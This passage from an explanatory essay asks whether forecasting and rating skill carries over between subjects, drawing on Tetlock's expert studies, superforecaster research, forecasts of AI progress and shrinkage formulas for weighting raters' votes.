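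Luck in the scores makes these correlations too low. In the standard formula, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by √(R₁ × R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the scores' reliabilities, or how well each score would correlate with a repeat of itself. If both reliabilities were 0.74, as in the Good Judgment Project's random halves, the true correlations would be about 0.53 and 0.42. These estimates are only illustrative, because Tetlock's experts answered different questions. On these estimates, an expert's record in one area of politics helps predict their accuracy in another, but leaves most of the differences between experts unexplained.

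### Superforecasters on laboratory tasks

In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) ran two online surveys, six months apart, of superforecasters, "regular" forecasters from the same tournaments and University of Pennsylvania undergraduates. The first had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters and 92 undergraduates. The second had 67 superforecasters, 90 regular forecasters and 186 undergraduates, and 52 of those superforecasters and 35 of those regular forecasters had also taken the first.

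Both surveys measured the probabilities people attach to phrases such as "likely". Participants imagined an intelligence report stating, for example, that it was "likely" that China would seize a certain reef in the South China Sea. They then gave their best estimate of the probability the writer meant, and the lowest and highest plausible values. The researchers paired five phrases, ranging from "almost impossible" to "almost certain", with different events.

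The researchers used this to measure consistency and discrimination. A consistent person reads "likely" in much the same way whatever the event, and gives it a narrow range. Discrimination here means giving different numbers to different phrases, which requires no knowledge of what happened. Superforecasters were no better than the others at keeping their reading the same across events, but they usually gave narrower ranges. In the second survey, their range for "likely" averaged 33 percentage points, against 41 for regular forecasters and 46 for undergraduates. They also put a bigger gap between "almost impossible" and "almost certain".

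Other tasks tested coherence, or following the rules of logic and probability. In a spy game, participants had to work out which of two teams had sent a coded message. They could steal two of four data logs, and a pair was useful only if it covered the same feature for both teams. Two medical stories tested whether people would choose the more informative of two tests, and whether they would decline a test that couldn't change the treatment. The second survey had five problems in updating a probability on new evidence, and an answer counted as correct if it was within one percentage point of the right value.

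| Task | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a useful pair of logs | 41% | 36% | 32% |
| Chose the more informative medical test | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Declined the useless medical test | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Cracked engine part | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Die and urns | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Breast cancer | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Jars of cookies | 55% | 28% | 28% |
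| HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |

Superforecasters were significantly better than both other groups on all five updating problems. The differences on the spy game weren't significant, and neither was their lead over regular forecasters on the useless test. Superforecasters who got an updating problem wrong were about as far off as others who did. More superforecasters knew Bayes' rule, the formula for such problems, or thought of using it, but those who didn't had no better intuition than other people.

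Mellers and colleagues then combined each person's scores into one. The combined score correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. Correcting for unreliable measurement raised these correlations to 0.73 and 0.84 (their discussion gives the second as 0.82). They suggested that good judgment may be more of a single thing than people had thought.

The corrected figures need some care. A correction this large implies that the combined scores had reliabilities of only about 0.4 and 0.5, so a good deal of the final correlation comes from the correction. Comparing an elite group with undergraduates also produces a stronger correlation than a sample of ordinary forecasters would. Correlations among the individual skills ranged from 0.08 to 0.39 and averaged 0.20. The groups also differed in experience, since the regular forecasters had worked alone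 with no training in probability, while the superforecasters had worked in elite teams.

More importantly for the firm, the study didn't test accuracy on other subjects. In the breast cancer problem, 1% of the women screened have cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of healthy women also test positive. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is therefore

0.01 × 0.80 / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%.

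The question supplies all the medical facts, so someone who can do the calculation may not know which drugs are dangerous together. A rater can also be perfectly consistent and wrong every time. The study shows that people who forecast well also tend to reason well with probabilities, which might help them on a new subject if they knew the facts or could find them out.

### Records and personal traits

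If part of forecasting skill is general, a test of intelligence or thinking style might detect it before forecasters have a track record. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied this with data from a later IARPA tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. The organizers randomly assigned forecasters to three research groups, and each season lasted only six to eight months, so the groups had to identify good forecasters quickly. Himmelstein and colleagues use the term "cold-start problem" for the difficulty of doing this before forecasters have a track record.

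The researchers compared forecasters' scores on tests taken before the season with their accuracy during it. They also adjusted for timing, because questions get easier as their closing dates approach, so someone who always answers late can look skilled. Intelligence tests predicted accuracy in both seasons. They were useful at first, when the researchers had few scored forecasts, but past accuracy became the better guide as more scores came in.

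In the first season, the forecasters were volunteers. Their past accuracy correlated with their later accuracy at 0.36, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 for the intelligence tests. In the second, they were workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who are probably more like the firm's raters. Their past accuracy correlated with later accuracy at 0.54, compared with about 0.3 for tests of number patterns and numeracy. A measure of open-minded thinking correlated with later accuracy at 0.15 in the first season and showed no correlation in the second.

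Atanasov and Himmelstein also reanalyzed data from the 515 Good Judgment forecasters who had worked alone, comparing many possible predictors of accuracy. In the table below, a positive number means that people with more of the trait were more accurate. For traits that depend on a person's forecasts, the researchers measured the trait on one half of the questions and accuracy on the other.

| What is known about the forecaster | Correlation with accuracy |
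|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.74 |
| Changes forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Changes forecasts often | 0.32 |
| Fluid intelligence (reasoning with patterns and numbers) | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Advanced degree | about 0 |
| Own rating of their expertise | 0.00 |
| Conscientiousness, as they describe it | −0.13 |

No trait predicted accuracy nearly as well as a record on similar questions, though a forecaster's distance from the crowd's forecasts predicted it fairly well and can be calculated without knowing any outcomes. People who rated themselves as experts on one set of questions almost always did so on the other (a correlation of 0.97), but these ratings were unrelated to their accuracy.

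Reasoning ability should help in any domain, but its correlation with forecasting accuracy is 0.27, which accounts for only about 7% of the variation in accuracy. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, the correlation between a reasoning test and accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50. If it fell because people were learning the job, a long track record may reflect more experience and less general ability than a short one does.

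Even the signs of a good forecaster may not carry over from one group of people to another. Tetlock's famous study of experts found that "foxes", who drew on many ideas, were better calibrated than "hedgehogs", who explained everything with one big idea. Among Good Judgment Project forecasters, this distinction had no significant relationship with accuracy. The project let almost any graduate join, whereas Tetlock had studied professional experts. People who have heard that foxes do better may also describe themselves as foxes.

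### A one-hour test of forecasting skill

A tournament takes months to identify good forecasters. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour alternative that combines cognitive tasks with real forecasting questions. Scores on the test's latest version explain 75% of the variance in people's accuracy about a wide variety of events, a correlation of about 0.87.

*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) lists thirteen cognitive tests that the same project tried out. Some are familiar, such as completing a series of numbers or a pattern of shapes. In others, people read graphs, continue a time series, or update a probability given new evidence. One measures "denominator neglect", the tendency to feel that 9 chances in 100 are better than 1 in 10. In the pilot study, 170 people recruited on Facebook took the tests and also made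 15 forecasts about economics, politics and popular entertainment.

According to the newsletter Telling the Future, whose author took part in the Good Judgment Project, an earlier version explained more than 60% of the variance, and the cognitive tasks alone explained about 40%. The forecasting questions add a lot, but they take a month or more to resolve, so the full score isn't available within the hour. Because that score depends partly on actual forecasts, the 75% doesn't mean that cognitive tasks alone can identify good forecasters.

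Even 40% is far more than the 7% for intelligence in the Good Judgment data. A wider range of tasks probably explains some of the gap, and sensitivity to base rates and skill at updating predict accuracy even after allowing for general intelligence. The people may also have varied more. Atanasov and Himmelstein point out that IQ would hardly predict anything in a tournament open only to people with an IQ above 140, because everyone's would be so high. The Good Judgment Project accepted only graduates willing to sit through two hours of tests, so its correlations may be lower than those in the general population.

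The test is better at finding weak forecasters than elite ones. Two-thirds of known superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile. If 20 out of 1,000 test takers were superforecasters, the top quarter would contain about 13 of them and 237 other people. Those others may still be good, since the top 20% of test takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. But the firm couldn't tell from the test which of them were the best.

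Part of the reason may be that many cognitive tests are too easy for the best forecasters. In the simplest models of test scores, the information a question gives about someone's ability is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is their chance of getting it right. A question they have a 50% chance of answering correctly gives about five times as much information as one they have a 95% chance of answering correctly. The Good Judgment Project's three numeracy questions had this problem, because between 86% and 93% of forecasters got each one right. Merkle and colleagues suggest choosing each test based on the person's previous results, so that strong forecasters get harder tests.

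Harder puzzles may not be enough, though, because Telling the Future suggests that the tests may still miss whatever separates the best forecasters from merely competent ones. One possible difference is effort over time, since people who spent longer on a question before forecasting were more accurate (a correlation of 0.30), as were people who updated often. An hour of puzzles can't show who will keep following the news for months.

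### Beyond politics and economics

AI Impacts argues that the methods of good forecasters, such as starting from how often similar events have happened, aren't specific to geopolitics. That is plausible, since people who forecast well in one region tended to do so in others. Superforecasters also came from fields such as pharmacy, law and photography, so most of them must have learned about the questions as they went along. But Atanasov and Himmelstein say the evidence about individual skill outside geopolitics and economics is still limited. To get better evidence, researchers would have to score the same people, working alone, on subjects as different as elections and drug trials, with enough questions in each to separate skill from luck.

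For the firm, the difference in the task may matter as much as the difference in subject. A forecaster has weeks to look things up, watch the situation develop and correct early mistakes, while a rater usually judges a medical answer only once. Frequent, small updates were among the best signs of a good forecaster, and someone whose accuracy came mainly from that habit would have no chance to use it as a rater.

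## Does knowing the subject beat a good record elsewhere?

Instead of relying on its coding raters, the firm could hire pharmacists, who know which drugs are dangerous together but have never rated a chatbot's answers. To choose between the two groups, it needs to know whether people who have studied a subject judge it better than people who have only done well on other subjects. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known study of how much such knowledge helps. Tetlock didn't quite find that experts do no better than chance, though people often cite the book as proof of that.

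### Experts, dilettantes and chimps

Tetlock ran a series of small tournaments from 1984 to 2003 in which 284 experts made about 28,000 predictions, as he recounts in *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*. The experts included officials, professors and journalists, and their politics ranged from Marxist to libertarian. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their field, as Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. The topics included inflation, presidential elections and the chance of open war on the Korean peninsula, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*.

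Tetlock usually offered experts three possible outcomes, such as an economy growing by less than 1.75%, by 1.75% to 3.25%, or by more than 3.25%. The experts divided ten points among the three according to how likely each seemed. Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and on discrimination (how well the probabilities separated what happened from what didn't). He compared the experts with a "chimp", an imaginary forecaster who gives every outcome the same chance.

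The chimp is surprisingly hard to beat because it is always perfectly calibrated. It gives each of the three outcomes a 33% chance, and one of them always happens, so outcomes given that chance happen exactly a third of the time. But the chimp has no discrimination, so an expert can beat it overall by gaining more on discrimination than they lose on calibration.

The experts barely beat the chimp overall, and overconfidence probably explains a good deal of this. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90% confident of something, it happened only about 70% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, their average Brier score for such forecasts would be

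0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.25,

which is what someone gets by always answering 0.5. If they had said 70%, they would have scored 0.21. These experts know something, since they are right 70% of the time, but they lose the whole benefit by overstating it. The firm could avoid much of this loss by asking its pharmacists which of two answers is better without asking how sure they are.

Tetlock also had experts forecast outside their specialty. These "dilettantes," as he called them, were about as accurate as the specialists. Years of experience made no clear difference either, and Collins notes that expertise raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. Tetlock wrote that "we reach the point of diminishing marginal predictive returns for knowledge disconcertingly quickly" (quoted in *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand's New Yorker review of his book). He saw no reason to think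 that leading political scientists were better at reading a new situation than journalists or attentive newspaper readers.

But the dilettantes were still professionals. A Middle East specialist who forecasts an election in Poland knows how elections and governments usually work. Tetlock also tested real beginners, psychology students at Berkeley, who did much worse than the experts and even worse than the chimp. So having some knowledge improved forecasts a lot, but adding more improved them little. A coding rater who has never studied medicine may be more like the students than the dilettantes.

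Among the professionals, a person's record was more useful than their field. Good calibration in an expert's specialty carried over to some extent to other subjects, and experts were little more accurate inside their specialty than outside it. If the firm were choosing between two physicians from different specialties, it might reasonably look at their records first.

Simply predicting that the recent past would continue was more accurate than either group of professionals, and more complex statistical models beat them by a wide margin.

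### Foxes and hedgehogs

The trait that best separated good experts from bad ones was whether they thought like foxes or hedgehogs. Tetlock borrowed the terms from an essay by Isaiah Berlin, in which a fox knows many things and a hedgehog knows one big thing. A hedgehog's big idea might be the power of free markets or the approach of environmental collapse. Foxes distrusted such ideas and were more willing to say they had been wrong. They beat hedgehogs on both discrimination and calibration.

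One difference was that foxes changed their minds more than hedgehogs when events surprised them. Tetlock used Bayes' rule to work out how far each expert should have moved, given what they had said beforehand. Foxes moved about 59% as far as they should have and hedgehogs about 19%, and some hedgehogs moved the wrong way. If the evidence called for a drop from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would have gone down to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about 74%.

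This difference mattered more when forecasters knew the subject. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts inside their own specialty, where we would expect them to do best. Similarly, *Forecasting tournaments* reports that experts with a high "need for closure", a dislike of leaving questions open, were especially likely to exaggerate how far they could beat chance on long-range questions in their own field. Perhaps people who know more can find more reasons to keep their existing beliefs.

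So the average result for specialists may hide two opposite effects. If foxes were four percentage points more accurate in their own field than outside it, and hedgehogs four points less accurate, a group with equal numbers of each would look no better than dilettantes, even though knowledge affects both. The firm would then want pharmacists who think like foxes, but a personality test probably wouldn't find them. In the later Good Judgment Project, more open-minded people were only slightly more accurate, and the distinction between foxes and hedgehogs made no clear difference.

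The hedgehogs said that their predictions had nearly come true, that they had been right to err on the side of caution, or that Tetlock hadn't waited long enough for the long-term trends to show. Tetlock adjusted the scoring in several ways to allow for these defences, and the foxes still scored better. The appeal to the long run is also weak because the hedgehogs believed in very different trends, so most of them must be wrong. When the economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs, Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner replied in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that each of his points had already been considered in the book or a later symposium.

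The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. It beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat only about 70% of individual foxes. Hedgehogs make large errors in different directions, and these partly cancel out when averaged. A firm that hires several specialists with strong and conflicting theories may therefore do better than their individual records suggest.

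Foxes also did worse on one task. Tetlock asked some experts about the chance that Canada would break up, then divided the question into many detailed scenarios involving elections, referendums and recessions. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.58, and for foxes it was 2.09, apparently because they could imagine a way for almost anything to happen. After the experts adjusted their numbers to add up to 1, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs, so even the foxes' advantage depended on how Tetlock put the question.

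### Were the questions fair to experts?

The economist Bryan Caplan admired the book but thought it made experts look worse than they are. In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, published on Bet On It, he argues that the questions were too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps because Tetlock had already divided the possible answers into sensible ranges. Without those ranges, a chimp guessing a growth rate might choose a million percent.

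Tetlock's questions were hard for experts because he left out those that would have struck them as "dumb". Bet On It's *Tackling Tetlock* points out that the omitted questions are mostly ones on which a field agrees. If so, Tetlock found experts overconfident on controversial subjects but didn't measure how they do on the settled core of their field, where they have the biggest advantage over everyone else.

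Collins replies that experts should be compared with a simple extension of recent trends, not with the chimp or the student. Anyone can extend a trend, so an expert's forecast is useful only if it is more accurate than that, and the forecasts of Tetlock's experts weren't. Collins grants that the experts may not have tried very hard, since they were filling in a survey with little at stake and probably answered many questions without much thought. Tetlock and his colleagues later made a similar point in *Forecasting tournaments*. The study had no public winners or losers, because Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity to get them to take part, and he hadn't designed it to bring out their best performance.

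The reply works for forecasting, but it doesn't address Caplan's point about settled questions. The firm can't learn from a trend line whether two drugs are safe together, whereas a pharmacist may already know. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the firm's medical questions have settled answers, which pharmacists get right 98% of the time and coding raters 75%, and that both groups are right 60% of the time on the other half, which is controversial. Pharmacists are then right 79% of the time overall and coding raters 67.5%, but a study that used only the controversial questions would find no difference. The firm should therefore expect medical knowledge to help more in its work than political knowledge did in Tetlock's.

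### Specialists against proven generalists

Tetlock compared experts with each other, and at that time nobody had identified a group of amateurs who were known to forecast well. After the Good Judgment Project found its superforecasters, many people came to believe that such generalists beat specialists on almost any subject. The researchers technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, looked for every study that could test this. (Arb is a research consultancy, and the other two names are usernames.)

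The reviewers found surprisingly few studies comparing forecasters with experts. In some, the experts had goals besides accuracy, and others had too few experts to produce a good combined forecast. The best study found that forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one study, an unpublished extension of earlier work, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better.

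The most famous claim is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts could read classified reports. According to one commenter on the review, the claim began when someone leaked tournament results to the newspaper columnist David Ignatius. Tetlock qualifies the figure with "reportedly". In a 2017 article, Mellers and colleagues stated the 30% figure as a finding about superforecasters and cited a study by Goldstein and colleagues.

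But Goldstein and colleagues compared two ways of combining forecasts. The analysts traded in a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. The Good Judgment Project used a formula that gave more weight to people with good records, relevant expertise and promising test results, then pushed the combined probability toward 0 or 1. Another commenter, who had checked the data, said the formula drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. Good Judgment, the project's successor company, later confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters. The reviewers had also assumed there was one, and they corrected their post.

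When the project's forecasters traded in a market of their own, they did about as well as the analysts. A simple average of the forecasters' probabilities did notably worse than the analysts' market. Much of the 30% therefore seems to come from the formula. Goldstein and colleagues chose that formula after seeing the results, though they said several others were within 2% of it.

The analysts weren't necessarily forecasting in their own specialties either. Someone who studies the Horn of Africa could bet on the price of the ruble. But *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) notes that the analysts in the market were a small group who had chosen to take part, and may have been better at forecasting than their colleagues. The errors could run in either direction, so the firm can't learn much about specialists and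 generalists from the 30%. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment thought it was a mistake to pit the two against each other, because the best results come from using both.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, allows a more direct comparison. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known.

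According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong…*, superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. As in Tetlock's study, the individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that current trends would continue.

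The two groups tied overall, but their relative accuracy varied widely by subject. The experts were more accurate on AI. Three of the questions asked how well AI would score on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (reading long passages). A fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

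| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters were closer than the experts on climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

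In both subjects, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which was a good guess for AI but a bad one for climate technology. Experts may be optimistic about their own fields because they chose ones they thought were about to change the world, or because they hear more about promising projects than outsiders do. Their better scores on AI could come partly from this optimism, which happened to suit a field that was moving very fast.

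The organizers had also hoped to use accuracy on the short-term questions to decide whose estimates of long-term risks to trust. But accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on any of the risks, so the most accurate participants didn't share a view that others could adopt. Nobody knows the answers to the long-term questions yet, so this isn't evidence that skill fails to carry over to them.

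### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022, technicalities and colleagues guessed, with 40% confidence, that expertise might matter more in complex subjects such as machine learning. They suggested looking for competent machine learning researchers who were excited about forecasting. Evidence from the next four years gave their guess some support.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts of the previous 18 months, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and most of what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

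Some of the misses were very large. In August 2025, Todd joined a forecasting panel that included experts, superforecasters and members of the public. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel predicted a lower score, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

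AI researchers made one of the worst forecasts. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at top AI conferences, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd didn't do well either, having given AI a 7% chance of such a success by the end of 2027. A researcher may know how to train a model without having thought much about how fast models improve.

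People who followed the subject closely did better on some of the same questions. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Most had found the survey through social media or a newsletter about AI. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less.

| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result |
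|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

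(OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% soon after the survey opened, and the organizers added this to the survey, so some respondents had less far to guess.)

The respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath a year earlier than Todd expected 32%, although Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel. Enthusiasm alone probably doesn't explain why they were right, because the half who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. The group also overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern, which suggests that they knew something about the benchmarks and weren't just guessing high on everything.

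A good record elsewhere seems to have helped too. Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests, came 14th out of 421, and Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third. These are only two people, but the firm might look for someone like either of them.

People who forecast AI well don't necessarily forecast other subjects well. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo was mostly right about technology. He expected chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then agents. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture, where he expected a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps. The technical forecasts in *AI 2027*, a later scenario by Kokotajlo and others, are also roughly on track, but the scenario had China bringing its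 AI labs under central control by mid-2026, and they still compete with each other. Nardo thinks such forecasters succeeded by taking steady trends in AI seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction, and there is no similar trend for how voters will react.

### Did base rates mislead the superforecasters?

Good forecasters usually start from a base rate, or how often similar things have happened before. This might explain why superforecasters did badly on AI. Most things don't change much in three years, so a forecaster who starts from that fact will do well on the price of hydrogen and badly on language models. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. A forecaster who has learned to expect less short-term change than other people will be wrong when a field is changing quickly.

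But a base rate depends on what the forecaster counts, such as the rate of growth or the number of points gained. Todd admits that he had not fully understood how benchmark scores grow. When they follow an exponential curve, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. If a score of 2% doubles every six months, it reaches 32% in two years. A forecaster who sees the first doubling and expects another two points every six months will predict 10%.

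Forecasters can also assume too low a rate of growth. Many of Epoch AI's respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Their starting figure was out of date, but even tripling the correct one, about $6.4 billion, would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8 times, to $30.4 billion. Todd had a similar problem in early 2025, when he couldn't tell whether a recent speedup in AI would last. He often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued.

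Reliance on base rates can't be the whole explanation, because superforecasters weren't pessimistic about every kind of AI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* emphasizes that in a February 2026 survey, they were the group most optimistic about AI's ability to forecast. Their median prediction was that AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting, by 2028. Good Judgment has an interest in defending superforecasters, but its point is fair. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on that test. So superforecasters expected faster progress than other groups did on the one AI skill they knew from their own work, which suggests that they lacked knowledge of the others.

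Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing half of a group of superforecasters the growth curves for AI benchmarks before they forecast. If this closed most of the gap with the experts, the superforecasters' general skill would be sound and they would only need better information. The firm could try the same thing cheaply by giving its best coding raters a good drug reference before they rate medical answers.

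### How many independent tests are there?

People who know the subject were closer on question after question about AI, but the questions are linked, so this is weaker evidence for subject knowledge than it looks. If language models improve faster than expected, they will probably beat expectations in mathematics, reading and coding at the same time, and the companies that sell them will probably earn more. Epoch AI notes that scores on its survey's five benchmarks are strongly correlated across models, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of capability.

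The four AI questions from the 2022 tournament give an idea of how much this matters. The experts gave the actual result 2.3 times the probability that superforecasters did for MATH, 3.5 times for MMLU, 2.2 times for QuALITY and 3.7 times for the Olympiad. If the questions were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If all four depended on whether AI progress sped up, they would count as roughly one question, and the results would favour the experts by perhaps 3 to 1.

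A standard formula covers the cases in between. If a forecaster's errors on any two of n questions have a correlation of ρ, the questions provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, the four AI questions are worth about 1.2. Even a correlation of 0.2 would reduce all 38 questions in the tournament to about 4.5. The true correlations are unknown, but most of the AI forecasts that Todd scored also depend on a single period of rapid progress. If progress had stalled in 2023, the same forecasts would have made superforecasters look wise and AI experts look like victims of hype.

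The firm could easily make this mistake in its own tests. If it compared pharmacists with its best coding raters on 40 questions about blood thinners, a coding rater who had recently read an article about warfarin might get most of them right, and a good pharmacist with one outdated belief might get many wrong. Forty questions about drugs unrelated to one another would take more work to write, but they would be a much better guide to who should rate the next drug question.

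## How much should a record from one domain count in another?

Suppose the firm keeps its coding raters on the medical work for now. One of them got 43 of 50 coding gold questions right (86%), while the average rater gets 70%. The firm shouldn't expect 86% from this rater on medicine. It should discount the score once because it was probably partly luck, and again because coding skill may help only partly with medicine.

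### The discount for luck

A rater's true accuracy in coding is the share of questions they would get right if the test never ended. Suppose it averages 70% across the firm's raters, with a standard deviation of 8 points, so that its variance is 0.08² = 0.0064. A real test adds luck. On n questions, the variance of luck is about mean × (1 − mean) / n, which here is 0.7 × 0.3 / 50 = 0.0042. True differences between raters therefore account for

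R = 0.0064 / (0.0064 + 0.0042) ≈ 0.60

of the variance in their scores. R is the reliability of the score, and it rises with the length of the test. It would be 0.23 for 10 questions and 0.94 for 500.

The rater scored 16 points above average. If 60% of the variance in scores comes from true differences in accuracy between raters, the best guess is that 60% of this lead is real, so the rater's true coding accuracy is probably about 70% + 0.60 × 16 ≈ 80%. Pulling an estimate toward the group average is called shrinkage.

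Educational testing uses the same formula. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, apply it to an imaginary trainee teacher who gets 12 of 30 mathematics questions right when the average is 19.4. The mathematics score has a reliability of 0.85, so her estimated true score is 19.4 + 0.85 × (12 − 19.4) = 13.1.

Shrinkage makes the firm underestimate outstanding raters. If a rater's true accuracy is 86%, the firm's estimate after 50 questions will average only about 80%. But most raters who score 86% aren't that good, and the firm can't tell from the score which ones are. Across all raters, the shrunken estimates have a smaller average squared error than the raw scores.

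### The discount for the change of subject

Call coding domain A and medicine domain B, and let r be the correlation across raters between true accuracy in the two. If these accuracies follow a joint bell curve, raters who are one standard deviation above average in A will average r standard deviations above average in B. Luck on the coding test has nothing to do with medicine, so the firm can simply multiply the two discounts:

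estimate for B = mean_B + r × (sd_B / sd_A) × R × (observed_A − mean_A)

The last bracket is the rater's lead on the coding test. R removes the part of that lead that was probably luck. The ratio of standard deviations converts coding points into medical points. If raters differ half as much in medicine, the same relative standing is worth half as many points. The correlation r keeps the part of the lead that carries over to medicine, and mean_B sets the baseline.

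Suppose medicine has the same average and spread as coding, and r is 0.5. The estimate is then

70% + 0.5 × 1 × 0.60 × 16 ≈ 75%.

A lead of 16 points has shrunk to about 5. The 0.5 is illustrative, though close to the corrected figure for calibration among Tetlock's experts.

 

The 75% estimate is still imprecise. The record reduces the variance in the firm's estimate of the rater's medical accuracy by only 15% (r² × R), which lowers the standard deviation from 8 points to 7.4. The rater's true medical accuracy could easily be anywhere from 60% to 89%.

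The firm also needs a value for mean_B, but it has no medical scores. An error in mean_B shifts every rater's estimate without changing their order. If the medical average is really 60%, this rater's estimate is 65%. Testing a random sample of raters on medicine would be a fairly cheap way to estimate the average, even if most raters remained unscored.

The bell-curve assumption matters too. In the earlier example of 90 attentive raters and ten who click at random, the correlation was 0.78 overall but zero among the attentive, and the overall average was 77%. An attentive rater with a true coding accuracy of 90% would get a medical estimate of 77% + 0.78 × 13 ≈ 87%, when the right figure is the attentive raters' average of 80%. The firm should estimate r only after removing the random clickers.

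### From accuracy to votes

The firm can turn each accuracy estimate, p, into a voting weight with the formula from the earlier three-rater example, ln(p / (1 − p)). The formula works because when a rater with accuracy p votes that an answer is safe, the vote multiplies the odds that it is safe by p / (1 − p). A second, independent vote multiplies the odds again, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

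The usual sources for this rule are Nitzan and Paroush (1982), *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*. Shapley and Grofman give the example of five people with accuracies of 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60%. Either of the best two alone is right 90% of the time, while a simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time. With the log-odds weights, the group is right 92.7% of the time, because the best two decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't.

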